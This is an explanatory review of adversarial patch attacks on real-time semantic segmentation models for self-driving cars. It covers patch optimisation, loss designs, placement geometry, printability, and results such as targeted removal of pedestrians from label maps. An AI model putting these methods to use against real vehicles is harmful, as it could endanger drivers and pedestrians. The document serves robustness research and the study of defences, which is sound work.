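# Real-world adversarial patch attacks on semantic segmentation models for autonomous driving

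## Road-scene segmentation and the patch threat

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Self-driving cars use it to detect where they can drive and what is in their way. An adversarial patch is a bounded image region whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a neural network predict wrongly when the region is in view. A patch printed as a poster and stuck on a billboard could in principle make a car's network label road as sidewalk or miss a pedestrian. The main dispute is whether this would happen on a real street, with a camera on a moving car, because most of the errors that researchers have reported come from tests on digital images.

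### From pixels to a driving decision

A segmentation network takes a colour image as a grid of numbers with H rows, W columns and three colour channels, each value scaled to between 0 and 1. It outputs a grid of the same height and width, with one score per class at each pixel. The class with the highest score becomes that pixel's label. A 1024 by 2048 street photograph has about 2.1 million pixels, so with 19 classes the network outputs about 40 million scores per frame.

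*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple but complete driving system that shows how a vehicle can use segmentation. A network sorts pixels into five classes (road, sidewalk, lane marking, dynamic object and miscellaneous static object). The software estimates the car's own lane from the road area and lane markings, and uses the same output to compute an obstacle mask meant to cover pedestrians, vehicles and other hazards. A rule-based planner then sets waypoints that keep the car on the road and clear of obstacles, or switches to a hazard stop, and a controller turns the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake. The system has no detailed map, so the planner depends entirely on the network for the layout of the street. The paper also tests two other drivers, both single networks that turn camera images directly into driving commands, with no separate segmentation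 stage for an attacker to target.

### How real-time models reach their speed

Accurate segmentation needs fine detail, because a distant traffic sign may cover only a few pixels, but it also needs context. *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a boat that an earlier network labelled as a car because the boat looked like one and the network made too little use of the river around it. The paper's model, PSPNet, computes a map of features at one eighth of the image's resolution. It averages that map over the whole image and over each cell of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 grids, then attaches these averages to the features at every location, so each pixel's label depends partly on a summary of the entire scene.

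This works well but is far too slow for driving. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2017) timed one pass of PSPNet over a full-size street image at 1,288 milliseconds in *ICNet for Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on High-Resolution Images*. A car at 50 km/h covers about 18 metres in that time. Here, a real-time model means one fast enough to process video as the vehicle moves.

The computation needed for a convolution, the basic operation of these networks, grows with the number of pixels, so halving both sides of an image cuts the work to a quarter. ICNet, which the same paper introduced, therefore runs its heavy network only on a copy of the image at a quarter of the original height and width, which takes 18 milliseconds. That branch alone scores 59.6% on mIoU, the standard accuracy measure defined below, and misses things like poles and traffic signs. Adding a light branch that works from a half-size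 copy raises the score to 66.5%, and adding a still lighter one that works from the full image raises it to 67.7%. The whole cascade takes 33 milliseconds.

In *BiSeNet*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2018) ran two paths in parallel. The detail path has only three convolution layers and keeps its features at one eighth of full resolution. The context path shrinks the image quickly through a lightweight network and ends with an average over the whole image, which captures the wide view with little computation. A fusion module joins the two paths near the end. Hong, Pan and colleagues (2021) designed DDRNet for road images in *Deep Dual-resolution Networks for Real-time and Accurate Semantic Segmentation of Road Scenes*. It also has two branches, but both are deep, and they exchange features several times. Its context module pools over several scales on a map at 1/64 of the image's resolution. For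 a 1024 by 1024 image, that map measures 16 by 16, so the extra pooling adds almost no time.

| Network | How it gathers context | Cityscapes test mIoU | Speed and graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | Pyramid of averages over a 1/8-resolution map | 81.2% | 0.78 frames/s, Titan X |
| ICNet | PSPNet on a quarter-size copy | 69.5% | 30 frames/s, Titan X |
| BiSeNet | Light path ending in a whole-image average | 68.4% | 105 frames/s, Titan XP |
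| DDRNet-23-slim | Multi-scale pooling on a 1/64-resolution map | 77.4% | 102 frames/s, 2080 Ti |

The speeds in the last three rows do not rank the designs fairly because they were measured on different graphics cards. PSPNet's 81.2% is also slightly inflated, since it came from a slower test procedure that took 51 seconds per image.

For an attacker, a network's pooling matters more than its speed. If a network averages features over the whole image, a patch in one corner has a route to change labels in the opposite corner. Every architecture in the table leaves this route open, including the fast ones. ICNet contains a PSPNet, BiSeNet's context path ends in a whole-image average, and DDRNet's context module includes one too. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) argues that attacks on slow networks are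 an unrealistic guide to driving, because fast networks usually lack the long sequence of context modules that may make the slow ones vulnerable. PSPNet was the weakest of four networks under patch attack, which partly supports this argument, but fast and slow networks differ only in degree.

### Scoring a segmentation

The usual score is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class, count the pixels that the network labels correctly as that class (true positives, TP), those it wrongly gives to the class (false positives, FP) and those of the class that it misses (false negatives, FN). Then

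IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

and mIoU is the average of this over classes. Mean accuracy, or mAcc, averages TP / (TP + FN) instead. It is the share of each class's true pixels that the network finds, and false positives enter it only as misses for some other class.

An image of 100 pixels might contain 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels. The network might label 6 of the pedestrian pixels correctly, label the other 4 as road, and label 2 road pixels as pedestrian.

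- Road has TP = 88, FP = 4 and FN = 2. Its IoU is 88/94 = 0.94 and its accuracy is 88/90 = 0.98.
- Pedestrian has TP = 6, FP = 2 and FN = 4. Its IoU is 6/12 = 0.50 and its accuracy is 6/10 = 0.60.

The mIoU is 0.72 and the mAcc 0.79, although 94 of the 100 labels are right. If the network labeled everything as road, including the pedestrian, 90% of its labels would still be right, but mIoU would fall to 0.45 and mAcc to 0.50. Both metrics average over classes, so a high score on a large class like road can't hide the loss of a small one.

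Even within a class, IoU favours objects that fill a large part of the image, as Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) warned in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. One pedestrian close to the camera can therefore outweigh several far away. Researchers also sum the pixel counts over the whole test set before calculating IoU. The resulting mIoU measures how much of the labelling a patch spoils, not how dangerous the errors are. Erasing a single pedestrian in a single frame would barely change the score, while turning a stretch of façade into vegetation might change it a good deal.

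### Cityscapes and CARLA

Cityscapes, introduced by Cordts and colleagues, is the standard source of street photographs for this work. By 2019 it had more than 100 benchmark entries, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019). The team drove through 50 cities, mostly in Germany, with a camera behind the windshield, and labelled 5,000 images pixel by pixel, which took more than an hour and a half per image. The images measure 1024 by 2048 pixels, and 19 classes count towards the score. The team published the labels for 2,975 training and 500 validation images but withheld the labels for the other 1,525 for benchmarking, so patch researchers tend to optimise on training images and report results on the validation set. The team chose not to record in heavy rain or snow, so Cityscapes results don't show how a patch performs in bad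 weather.

An experimenter can also only paste a patch onto a photograph, and a pasted patch lacks the perspective, shading and blur of a real poster. CARLA, the driving simulator that Dosovitskiy and colleagues released with the driving system described above, partly solves this problem. An experimenter can put the patch on a billboard in a simulated town, drive past it, and render what the camera would record. The simulator also provides the camera's exact position and the correct label of every pixel, which would take a person hours to produce for a real street. Researchers still use CARLA widely. For example, *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses version 0.9.15 and several of its built-in towns.

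Scores on Cityscapes and CARLA are not directly comparable. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues had to retrain their networks on CARLA images to get acceptable performance there. Even after retraining, with no patch in view, DDRNet scored between 0.54 and 0.64 at the three simulated street corners where the team had placed billboards, compared with 0.78 on Cityscapes. Part of the reason is that a class with only a few pixels in the scene can drop to an IoU of zero and lower the average. A CARLA score of 0.55 under attack therefore may not mean that the patch did any damage.

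### What the attacker controls

Most published attacks on neural networks change the pixel values in the image file. To do that to a car, an attacker would have to break into the link between its camera and its computer, and Rossolini and colleagues point out that an attacker with that access could do more effective things than fool a segmentation network. A patch attacker needs to control only one surface in the scene, such as a billboard or a road sign, and can print anything on it. The attacker cannot change the camera's data or control the distance, angle and light in which the car will see the surface. The patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, because people expect billboards to stand out.

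Threat models also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how to change each pixel of the patch to make the errors worse. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, but can optimise the patch on other networks and hope that it transfers, or search for a patch by reinforcement learning, which *PatchCleanser* (2021) mentions in its review of earlier attacks. White-box tests are the natural place to start, because a network that withstands an attacker who knows everything about it is less likely to be fooled by one who knows less. However, they are a poor estimate of what an attacker without that knowledge could do with a printed patch.

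Any patch hides part of the street, so Nesti and colleagues compared each optimised patch with a random, unoptimised patch of the same size. ICNet scored 0.78 on clean Cityscapes images, 0.60 with a random patch of 300 by 600 pixels (about 9% of the image), and 0.38 with an optimised patch of that size. Having a large rectangle in the picture therefore accounts for 0.18 of the 0.40 loss, and the optimisation accounts for the other 0.22.

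Scores also depend on which pixels are counted. In their follow-up study, Rossolini and colleagues excluded the patch's own area from the Cityscapes scores, and the random patch then lowered ICNet's score only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75. Most of the random patch's apparent effect in the earlier study therefore probably came from the pixels it covered, which the network could hardly label correctly when the patch hid the original scene. Scores that include the patch area should be reported in a separate column from scores that exclude it.

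### Early attacks

The wider field goes back to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in a 2014 conference paper that small, well-chosen changes to an image could fool strong image classifiers. Attacks on segmentation followed, and by December 2017 the survey *Adversarial Examples* cited three papers on them. In one of these, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) produced a single, barely visible noise pattern that removed all pedestrians from a network's output and left most of the rest unchanged. However, the pattern had to cover the whole image, which a poster in the scene cannot do. In *Adversarial Patch*, also from December 2017, Brown, Mané and colleagues printed a sticker that changed a classifier's output from banana, with 97% confidence, to toaster, with 99%. They thought this worked because a classifier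 must pick out the one most salient object, and they predicted that a segmentation network would label the patch a toaster and leave the rest of the image unaffected. Krishna Kanth Nakka and Mathieu Salzmann found otherwise in 2020, when they changed a confined area of driving images and altered the labels of objects elsewhere, though only on networks too slow for a car and only by editing the images digitally. Nesti and colleagues (2022) were the first to test real-time driving models against patches meant for the physical world, using Cityscapes photographs, billboards in the CARLA simulator and finally a printed poster one metre by two.

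## How an adversarial patch is computed

To compute a patch, an attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the patch's pixels to increase the network's errors on a set of images. This resembles training in reverse, since training adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Nesti and colleagues developed a procedure for attacking road-scene models this way, and Rossolini and colleagues extended it to use several patches at once and to cause errors the attacker chooses.

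### The optimisation loop

The patch, δ, is a grid of colour values between 0 and 1, and it starts out random. The attacker also needs the network f with its weights, a set of street images X, and a label y for every pixel in them. The procedure then repeats these steps:

1. Alter the patch's brightness, contrast or noise at random, to imitate changing light and an imperfect camera.
2. Choose where the patch goes in the image, and at what size and angle.
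3. Replace the image's pixels there with the altered patch.
4. Run the network on the patched image to get class scores for every pixel.
5. Compute a loss, a single number that grows as the network's labels get worse.
6. Work back through the network and the earlier steps to find the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a slight change in each value of the patch.
7. Move the patch's values a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and clip any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1, since no printed colour can be brighter than white or darker than black.

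In symbols, the attacker is looking for

δ* = argmax over δ of E[ L(f(x̃), y) ], with x̃ = g(x, ζ(δ), η).

Here ζ is a change of light or noise, η is a placement, g is the pasting operation and L is the loss. E is the average over all the images, changes and placements. There are too many combinations to compute that average exactly, so each update works from a sample:

δ(t+1) = clip[0,1]( δ(t) + ε · Σ ∇L(f(x̃), y) ),

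where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the patch and ε is the step size. For their Cityscapes patches, Nesti and colleagues made 200 passes, or epochs, over 250 training images. They used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step for each value, with a learning rate of 0.5 that they found by trial.

Because the sum runs over many images, the result is a universal patch, meant to work on streets that were not in the training set. A poster needs this property because it can't change between video frames. If there are two patches, each gets its own gradient from the shared loss, so the optimisation can make them reinforce each other.

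The labels need not come from a person. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) optimised the patch for their printed poster on photographs of their own city, which had no labels, so they used the network's predictions on the unpatched photographs instead (*Supplementary material*). The optimisation therefore counted any departure from those predictions as an error, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

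### Random placement

A patch optimised for one position and one lighting condition may fail when either changes. In a 2018 conference paper, Anish Athalye and three colleagues introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) to address this problem. EOT optimises an object over many random changes so that it works on average across them. Steps 1 and 2 of the loop apply EOT.

How much protection this gives depends on the range of the changes. For Cityscapes, Nesti and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the colour range and scaled the patch to between 80% and 120% of its original size. They also moved its centre by up to half its width sideways and half its height up or down. The centre of a 200 by 400 pixel patch therefore stays within 200 pixels horizontally and 100 pixels vertically of the middle of the 1024 by 2048 image. They kept the range small because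 this made the optimisation faster and more stable. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, had already found that sampling positions over the whole image made their optimisation unstable, so they used one or a few fixed positions.

These settings cover only a small part of what a moving car's camera would record. In the Cityscapes optimisation, the patch always faces the camera squarely, stays near the middle of the frame and varies little in size. A roadside billboard usually stands at an angle to the camera, and it grows and moves towards the edge of the frame as the car approaches. EOT could in principle include all of these changes, but each added transformation makes the average loss harder to optimise.

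Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, apply the random changes only to the street image. They scale each image by a factor between 0.5 and 2, crop it to 1024 by 1024 pixels, sometimes flip it, and then paste an unaltered patch of 200 by 200 pixels at the centre. They argue that this is more realistic, because the camera's images will vary in angle and light while the attack should work in its standard form. This seems wrong for a printed patch. The camera records the patch along with the rest of the street, so a change in distance or light alters how the patch looks too. Their method prepares the patch for many different streets, but not for appearing smaller, darker or tilted.

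### Scene-specific placement

A billboard doesn't move, so an attacker who knows exactly where it stands can calculate how it will look from any point on the road. Nesti and colleagues use this in their scene-specific attack. It runs the same loop, but step 2 computes the correct placement for each image instead of drawing one at random. Step 1 still varies the light and noise. For this attack, they changed brightness and contrast by 10% and added noise with a standard deviation of 10%.

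The calculation needs the billboard's position and orientation, the camera's position and orientation for each image, and the camera's intrinsic matrix, which holds its focal length and image centre. CARLA supplies all of these. The supplementary material by Nesti and colleagues sets out the geometry. Take a corner of the patch at the point p_S, measured in the billboard's own coordinates. Two matrices, each combining a rotation with a shift, convert that point first into world coordinates and then into the camera's:

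p_C = T(world to camera) · T(billboard to world) · p_S.

Suppose the converted point lies X metres to the right of the camera's axis, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead. Its position in the image, in pixels, is

u = f · X/Z + c_x, v = f · Y/Z + c_y,

where f is now the focal length in pixels and (c_x, c_y) is the image centre. Once the software has projected all four corners, it computes the warp that carries the flat patch onto them. The team used Kornia, a software library whose image operations are differentiable, so the gradient can pass back through the warp to the patch.

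With CARLA's default field of view of 90 degrees and an image 2,048 pixels wide, the focal length f is 1,024 pixels. The simulated patches measured 3.75 by 7.5 metres. Seen face-on, one fills about 192 by 384 pixels at 20 metres and 77 by 154 at 50 metres, which is about a sixth of the area.

This geometry also affects what resolution the patch should have. In tests on ICNet in CARLA, the attack weakened when the patch had too many or too few pixels. According to the supplementary material, if there are too many, each one becomes smaller than a pixel of the camera image and detail is lost, while too few leave the optimiser little to adjust. The best resolution makes one patch pixel cover about one image pixel. No single resolution can do this at every distance. The team chose 150 by 300 pixels, which in the example above matches the camera's pixels at about 26 metres.

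In the simulator, this placement usually worked better than random placement. Using it on a real street would take much more work, because the attacker would need photographs of the surface from several viewpoints, the camera data for each, and a digital model of the scene. CARLA can import street layouts from OpenStreetMap, but someone must model the objects by hand, and badly modelled objects could prevent the patch from working as well on the real street. The team had not tried the method outside the simulator.

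### Why plain cross-entropy is weak

The obvious loss for step 5 is the training loss, cross-entropy. If a network gives a pixel's true class the probability p, the pixel's cross-entropy is −log p, and the loss for the image is the average over pixels. Training lowers this loss, so an attacker might try to raise it. Nakka and Salzmann based their attacks on this loss.

A higher average loss doesn't necessarily mean more wrong labels, however. If the network already gets a pixel wrong, with p = 0.05, pushing p down to 0.01 adds 1.6 to that pixel's loss and changes no label. If the network gets a pixel right, with p = 0.9, lowering p to 0.45 may be enough to flip the label but adds only 0.7. The first change therefore raises the optimiser's objective more than twice as much as the second, although it produces no new error.

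The gradients favour the wrong pixels as well. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, give bounds on the gradient of a pixel's cross-entropy with respect to its class scores. For K classes, its squared length lies between

K/(K−1) · (1−p)² and (1−p) + (1−p)².

Both bounds rise as p falls. With 19 classes, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the class scores is at most 0.11 for the pixel at p = 0.9 and at least 0.95 for the pixel at p = 0.05. The gradient is therefore at least 2.9 times as long for the pixel that is already misclassified as for the one that is still classified correctly. Each pixel's effect on the patch update also depends on how strongly the patch can influence that pixel.

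A segmentation network outputs millions of labels where a classifier outputs one, and the changes that would flip different pixels' labels can conflict, as Metzen and colleagues had already noticed. A patch leaves less room than most attacks to resolve these conflicts, since a patch of 200 by 400 pixels gives the attacker 240,000 colour values with which to alter about two million labels.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, measured this problem for perturbations spread over the whole image. They tracked the loss and the share of misclassified pixels during the attack, and found that the pixels already misclassified dominated the loss. Attacks with plain cross-entropy still worked but needed many steps, and stopping such an attack early makes a network look more robust than it is. In their tests, 100 steps could bring the Cityscapes mIoU of a PSPNet trained to resist perturbations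 close to zero.

### The split loss

Nesti and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the still-correct pixels' contribution was getting lost in the total, so they separated the two groups. Let N be the set of all pixels in the image and Ñ the pixels under the patch. The patch's own pixels drop out of the loss, because the attacker wants errors elsewhere. Let Υ be the set of pixels outside the patch that the network still labels correctly. The cross-entropy outside the patch then splits into two sums:

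L_correct = Σ −log p_i over the pixels in Υ,

L_wrong = Σ −log p_i over the other pixels outside the patch.

Adding these sums back together would return the plain cross-entropy, with the same imbalance. Instead, the method computes a gradient for each sum, divides each gradient by its own length, and mixes the results:

∇L = γ · ∇L_correct / ‖∇L_correct‖ + (1 − γ) · ∇L_wrong / ‖∇L_wrong‖.

Dividing by the length leaves only a direction. However large L_wrong becomes, its gradient enters the mix with length 1, so γ alone decides how much each group counts. (Both papers call the still-correct sum L_M in their equations, but their prose describes L_M as the loss of the misclassified pixels. The equations are the version that makes sense.)

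The attacker can fix γ at any value from 0 to 1 or let it follow the progress of the attack:

γ = |Υ| / |N \ Ñ|,

which is the share of pixels outside the patch that the network still gets right. For a patch of 200 by 400 pixels on a Cityscapes image, the numbers work out as follows. The image has 2,097,152 pixels and the patch covers 80,000, which leaves 2,017,152 outside. If the network still labels 90% of those correctly, Υ has about 1,815,000 pixels and γ is 0.9. The update is then 0.9 times the direction that hurts the correct pixels plus 0.1 times the direction that makes the wrong ones worse. Even if the two directions were exactly opposed, the patch would still move in the direction that creates new errors.

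Under plain cross-entropy, the balance could be very different. Suppose a tenth of the pixels are wrong, all with p = 0.05, and the rest are correct, all with p = 0.9. The wrong pixels then account for 76% of the loss.

γ decreases as more pixels are misclassified. When half the pixels are still correct, the directions for correct and misclassified pixels get equal weight. When only a fifth are still correct, the misclassified pixels get a weight of 0.8, so further optimization mainly strengthens existing errors.

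Nesti and colleagues compared the losses by optimising a 200 by 400 patch against ICNet, which looked like the most robust of their models on Cityscapes. They tried six fixed values of γ from 0.5 to 1, the adaptive γ, and plain cross-entropy, computed both over the whole image and without the patch's pixels. With EOT, the split loss converged around epoch 25, while both versions of cross-entropy were still falling slowly at epoch 200, after nearly six hours. Without EOT, every loss converged within about 10 epochs, but the split loss still ended at a lower mIoU.

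Every value of γ beat cross-entropy in this test, including 0.5, which gives the two groups equal weight throughout. This suggests much of the gain comes from separating and normalising the gradients, and less from the exact choice of γ. One of the cross-entropy versions also left out the patch's pixels, so leaving them out can't explain the gain. The team used the adaptive γ for its main Cityscapes results because it worked best overall across several tests. In CARLA, again on ICNet, the split loss beat cross-entropy for almost all values of γ.

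### Other ways to weight the pixels

Gu and colleagues use a similar split in their whole-image attack, SegPGD, but set the weights by the clock. The correct pixels' loss gets a weight of 1 − λ and the wrong pixels' loss a weight of λ, where

λ(t) = (t − 1) / 2T

at step t of T. The attack begins by counting only the correct pixels and ends by counting both groups almost equally. Gu and colleagues warn against leaving λ at zero. If the attack ignores the pixels it has already fooled, some of them return to their correct labels within a few steps.

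The loss that Shekhar and colleagues use for patches does exactly this. It averages the cross-entropy over the still-correct pixels and ignores the others, which removes γ and makes the loss easier to analyse. The update uses only the sign of the gradient:

δ ← δ + 0.005 · sign(∇L),

followed by clipping. Every colour value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, so a value needs 200 steps in one direction to go from 0 to 1. With 2,975 training images in batches of six, 30 epochs give about 15,000 updates, which is plenty.

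Normalising the gradient would make no difference here, because its sign doesn't depend on its length. The method is close to the split loss with γ fixed at 1, a setting that also beat plain cross-entropy in the ICNet comparison. The warning from Gu and colleagues may still apply. When Shekhar and colleagues trained a patch against PIDNet-L, the largest of three versions of a real-time model, the IoU for road rose slightly after epoch 15 while the scores for most other classes kept falling. Road pixels returning to their correct label would produce that pattern, but so would fewer pixels elsewhere being mislabelled as road.

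| Loss | Weight on still-correct pixels | Weight on already-wrong pixels | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | Patch or whole image |
| Split loss, Nesti and colleagues | γ, the share still correct | 1 − γ | Patch |
| SegPGD, Gu and colleagues | Falls from 1 to about 0.5 | Rises from 0 to about 0.5 | Whole image |
| Correct pixels only, Shekhar and colleagues | 1 | 0 | Patch |

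In the split loss the weights apply to gradients of equal length, while in the other rows they apply to the losses themselves.

Some attacks weight pixels on a continuous scale instead of dividing them into two groups. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) describes CosPGD as weighting each pixel by how closely the network's output matches the correct answer, so confidently wrong pixels count for little. Matyasko and colleagues multiply each pixel's gradient by p^(1−q), where the attacker sets q. A q below 1 reduces the influence of pixels with a small p. They found no single q that worked best for every dataset, network and attack strength, so their method starts with q below zero and raises it to 1, where the loss becomes plain cross-entropy. This schedule had the best average rank among six attacks, each run for 300 steps. They tested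 it only on faint perturbations of the whole image, so whether the advantage extends to patches is unknown. OmniPatch, which targets networks the attacker has not seen, uses a two-stage loss.

### Choosing the errors

The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning any error counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker creates a false label map, y_t, and adjusts the patch to bring the network's output closer to it. The loss now measures the output's distance from y_t, so the attacker lowers the loss instead of raising it.

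Rossolini and colleagues make false maps in two ways, both meant to make one class disappear. The simpler way relabels every pixel of that class as one other class, for example by changing all road to sidewalk. This can produce an implausible map. If a pedestrian in front of a building is relabeled as road, the map shows a person-shaped area of road in the middle of the building.

The alternative is nearest-neighbour replacement, which Metzen and colleagues had used for their pedestrian-removing noise pattern. For each pixel of the attacked class, it finds the closest pixel of any other class and copies that pixel's label, so a pedestrian's feet become sidewalk and the head becomes building. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes the result of one such attack as a "plausible but wrong" segmentation. This is more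 dangerous than an obviously wrong one, because a later stage of the driving system might reject a road that runs up a wall but would probably accept an empty sidewalk.

Metzen and colleagues built their false maps from the network's predictions, reasoning that an attacker wouldn't have the true labels. Nakka and Salzmann did the same when they relabelled vehicles as the nearest background class.

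A targeted attack has to change the network's predictions for the chosen class while preserving those for the rest of the image, and these two aims can conflict. Most of the target label map already matches the network's output at the start, so minimizing cross-entropy can make those matching predictions more confident instead of changing the chosen class. Metzen and colleagues therefore set a pixel's loss to zero once the network predicted the desired label with more than 75% confidence. Nakka and Salzmann used a threshold of 30%.

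The split loss handles this through γ, but the useful values are reversed. With y_t in place of y, the "correct" pixels in the equations are those that already match the false map, and the "wrong" ones are those the attacker still has to change. If the attacker wants to hide only a few pedestrians, nearly every pixel already matches at the start, so the adaptive formula would set γ close to 1 and put almost all the weight on pixels that need no change. Rossolini and colleagues found that values below 0.5 worked best, which fits this explanation. They tested this in 100 separate single-image attacks meant to hide pedestrians, and the split loss again beat plain cross-entropy.

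### Smoothness and printability

An optimiser left to itself tends to produce patches full of fine noise, with neighbouring pixels in unrelated colours. A printer and a camera both blur such detail. Nesti and colleagues discourage it with a smoothness loss, which adds up the squared differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right:

L_S = Σ [ (δ(i+1, j) − δ(i, j))² + (δ(i, j+1) − δ(i, j))² ].

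A jump from 0.2 to 0.8 between two neighbouring pixels adds 0.36 to the penalty. Spreading the same change over four equal steps adds only 0.09 in total, so the penalty favours gradual transitions and broad areas of colour.

The non-printability score deals with colours that a printer can't reproduce. For a pixel with colour p and a printer with a palette C of printable colours, it is

L_N(p) = Π ‖p − c‖ over all c in C,

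averaged over the patch's pixels. The product is zero if the pixel matches any colour in the palette, and it grows as the pixel moves away from all of them.

The attack has to raise the adversarial loss while keeping both penalties low. In an untargeted attack, the adversarial loss keeps growing and would soon outweigh the penalties if the method simply added the terms. The method therefore normalises each gradient before weighting it, as it does inside the split loss. An attacker who knows of a particular defence can add a term to counter it in the same way.

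For the published experiments, the team weighted the adversarial loss at 1, the smoothness loss at 0.1 and the printability score at 0. They described smoothness as crucial for transfer to the real world but found that the printability score was not strictly necessary. With its weight at zero, the optimisation did not restrict the patch to printable colours. The team also acknowledged in the supplementary material that the Cityscapes patches have unrealistic brightness and colour for the scenes around them, which makes them more likely to become less effective under real light and shadow.

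## Tests on street photographs with full access to the model

Nakka and Salzmann call an attack indirect if it alters one part of an image to change the network's labels in another. In their tests on street photographs, the attacker may alter only pixels of static classes, such as road, building and sky, and tries to make the network give people, cars, bicycles and other movable objects the label of the nearest static region. A successful attack removes a car from the label map without changing any of the car's pixels.

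### How a local change spreads

In their 2019 preprint, Nakka and Salzmann ran this attack on 150 Cityscapes validation images, reduced to 512 by 1024 pixels, in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the picture. They compared five networks that gather context in different ways, and kept the altered pixels at least a set distance from every movable object. Their results below are the percentages of the objects' pixels that the networks gave the false label.

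| Network | How it gathers context | 0 pixels away | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Ordinary convolutions with a limited view | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | Convolutions with widely spaced inputs | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | Weighted sums over all locations | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | Averages over regions and the whole image | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | Learned links between all locations | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

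The attack stopped once it reached 90%, so the first column can't separate the last three networks. At 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width, the attacker could do nothing to FCN but still relabelled most of the targeted pixels in PSPNet and PSANet. Some of the decline from left to right comes from the attacker having fewer pixels to alter as the gap widens, rather than from the distance itself. When the team limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, PSPNet's figure fell to 23% at 100 pixels and to zero at 150, while PSANet's stayed at 66% and 44%.

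The networks differ in how far information travels inside them. In an ordinary convolution, each output depends on a small neighbourhood of inputs, so a local change spreads only a little with each layer. A pixel's label therefore depends mostly on what surrounds it. Whole-image pooling lets a local change affect labels anywhere in the image in one step.

PSPNet's feature map for a full-size Cityscapes image has 128 by 256 cells, or 32,768. A patch of 200 by 400 pixels covers about 1,250 of them, or 3.8%. If the patch raises some feature by 26 units in each of those cells, the average over the whole map rises by one unit. The network then attaches that average to every cell, including those far from the patch where the image is unchanged. Labels change wherever the shift outweighs the local evidence. Because averaging dilutes the patch's influence, the patch must produce extreme feature values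 or push many features the same way at once. Rossolini and colleagues describe such over-activation, meaning internal values far above those that clean images produce, as a common symptom of an attack.

Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks because they use more context. Their results support the link to context better than the link to accuracy. DRN and DANet were both easier to attack than FCN from 50 pixels away, although all three had similar mIoU on unaltered images (0.64 for DRN, 0.67 for DANet and 0.66 for FCN). FCN, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet also share the same backbone, the large network that extracts the basic features, so their context modules are the most likely cause of the differences in their sensitivity.

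The same paper tests a universal pattern placed at the centre of every image. The team optimised it on 100 Cityscapes images and tested it on 400 others, counting any changed label as a success. A pattern covering 9% of the image changed 18% of FCN's labels, 28% of DRN's, 42% of DANet's, 83% of PSPNet's and 90% of PSANet's. For FCN, the changed area was about twice the pattern's own area at every size tested, so the changes stayed close to the pattern. For PSANet, a pattern covering 1% of the image changed 37% of the labels.

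The attack makes limited changes to the photograph's own pixels, so the scene still shows through the pattern. When the pattern covered 2.3% of the image, no colour value changed by more than 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. A poster, by contrast, hides the scene behind it but can use any printable colour. The figures are good evidence that context spreads errors across an image, but weak evidence of how many errors a printed patch would cause.

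### Writing a chosen class into a distant spot

A driver might care more about a particular false object than about errors in general. In *IPatch*, Mirsky (2021) tried to make a patch in one part of an image cause the model to predict a chosen class in another part, such as pavement in the middle of the road. He calls this a remote adversarial patch.

The attacker picks a target region and a class, then optimises the patch using only the network's output in that region. Large random changes in the patch's position often stopped the optimisation from converging, so Mirsky introduced them gradually. The patch begins near one position, and the range of positions grows by one pixel whenever training settles or a time limit passes. In a test on 70,000 street images, this approach overtook training that used the full range from the start, and ended 35% ahead.

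Mirsky trained 37 segmentation models on CamVid, a set of street images taken from a car, at a resolution of 360 by 480 pixels. The models combined eight feature extractors with five architectures, including PSPNet. He counted an attack as successful if the model assigned the chosen class to at least 80% of the target region, and he left out images where the class was already there. The journal version of *IPatch* (Mirsky, 2023) reports an average success rate of up to 93% on the four best-performing classes, depending on the model.

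Patches made for a single image began to work at a width of 60 to 75 pixels, and nearly all succeeded at 100 pixels, about a fifth of the image's width. Success also depended heavily on the class. Mirsky found it easier to extend an existing region than to create an isolated one, such as a tree in the middle of the road. Patches placed far from the target, in the bottom right of the image, were much less effective for the tree and sky classes. Mirsky thinks this is because they have less context to exploit there.

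He then optimised patches over many images and random positions, and tested them on images they had not been trained on. The success rate for building fell from 65% to 25%, while the rate for tree rose from 50% to about 98%. (The paper prints "0.98%" but discusses the result as an improvement.)

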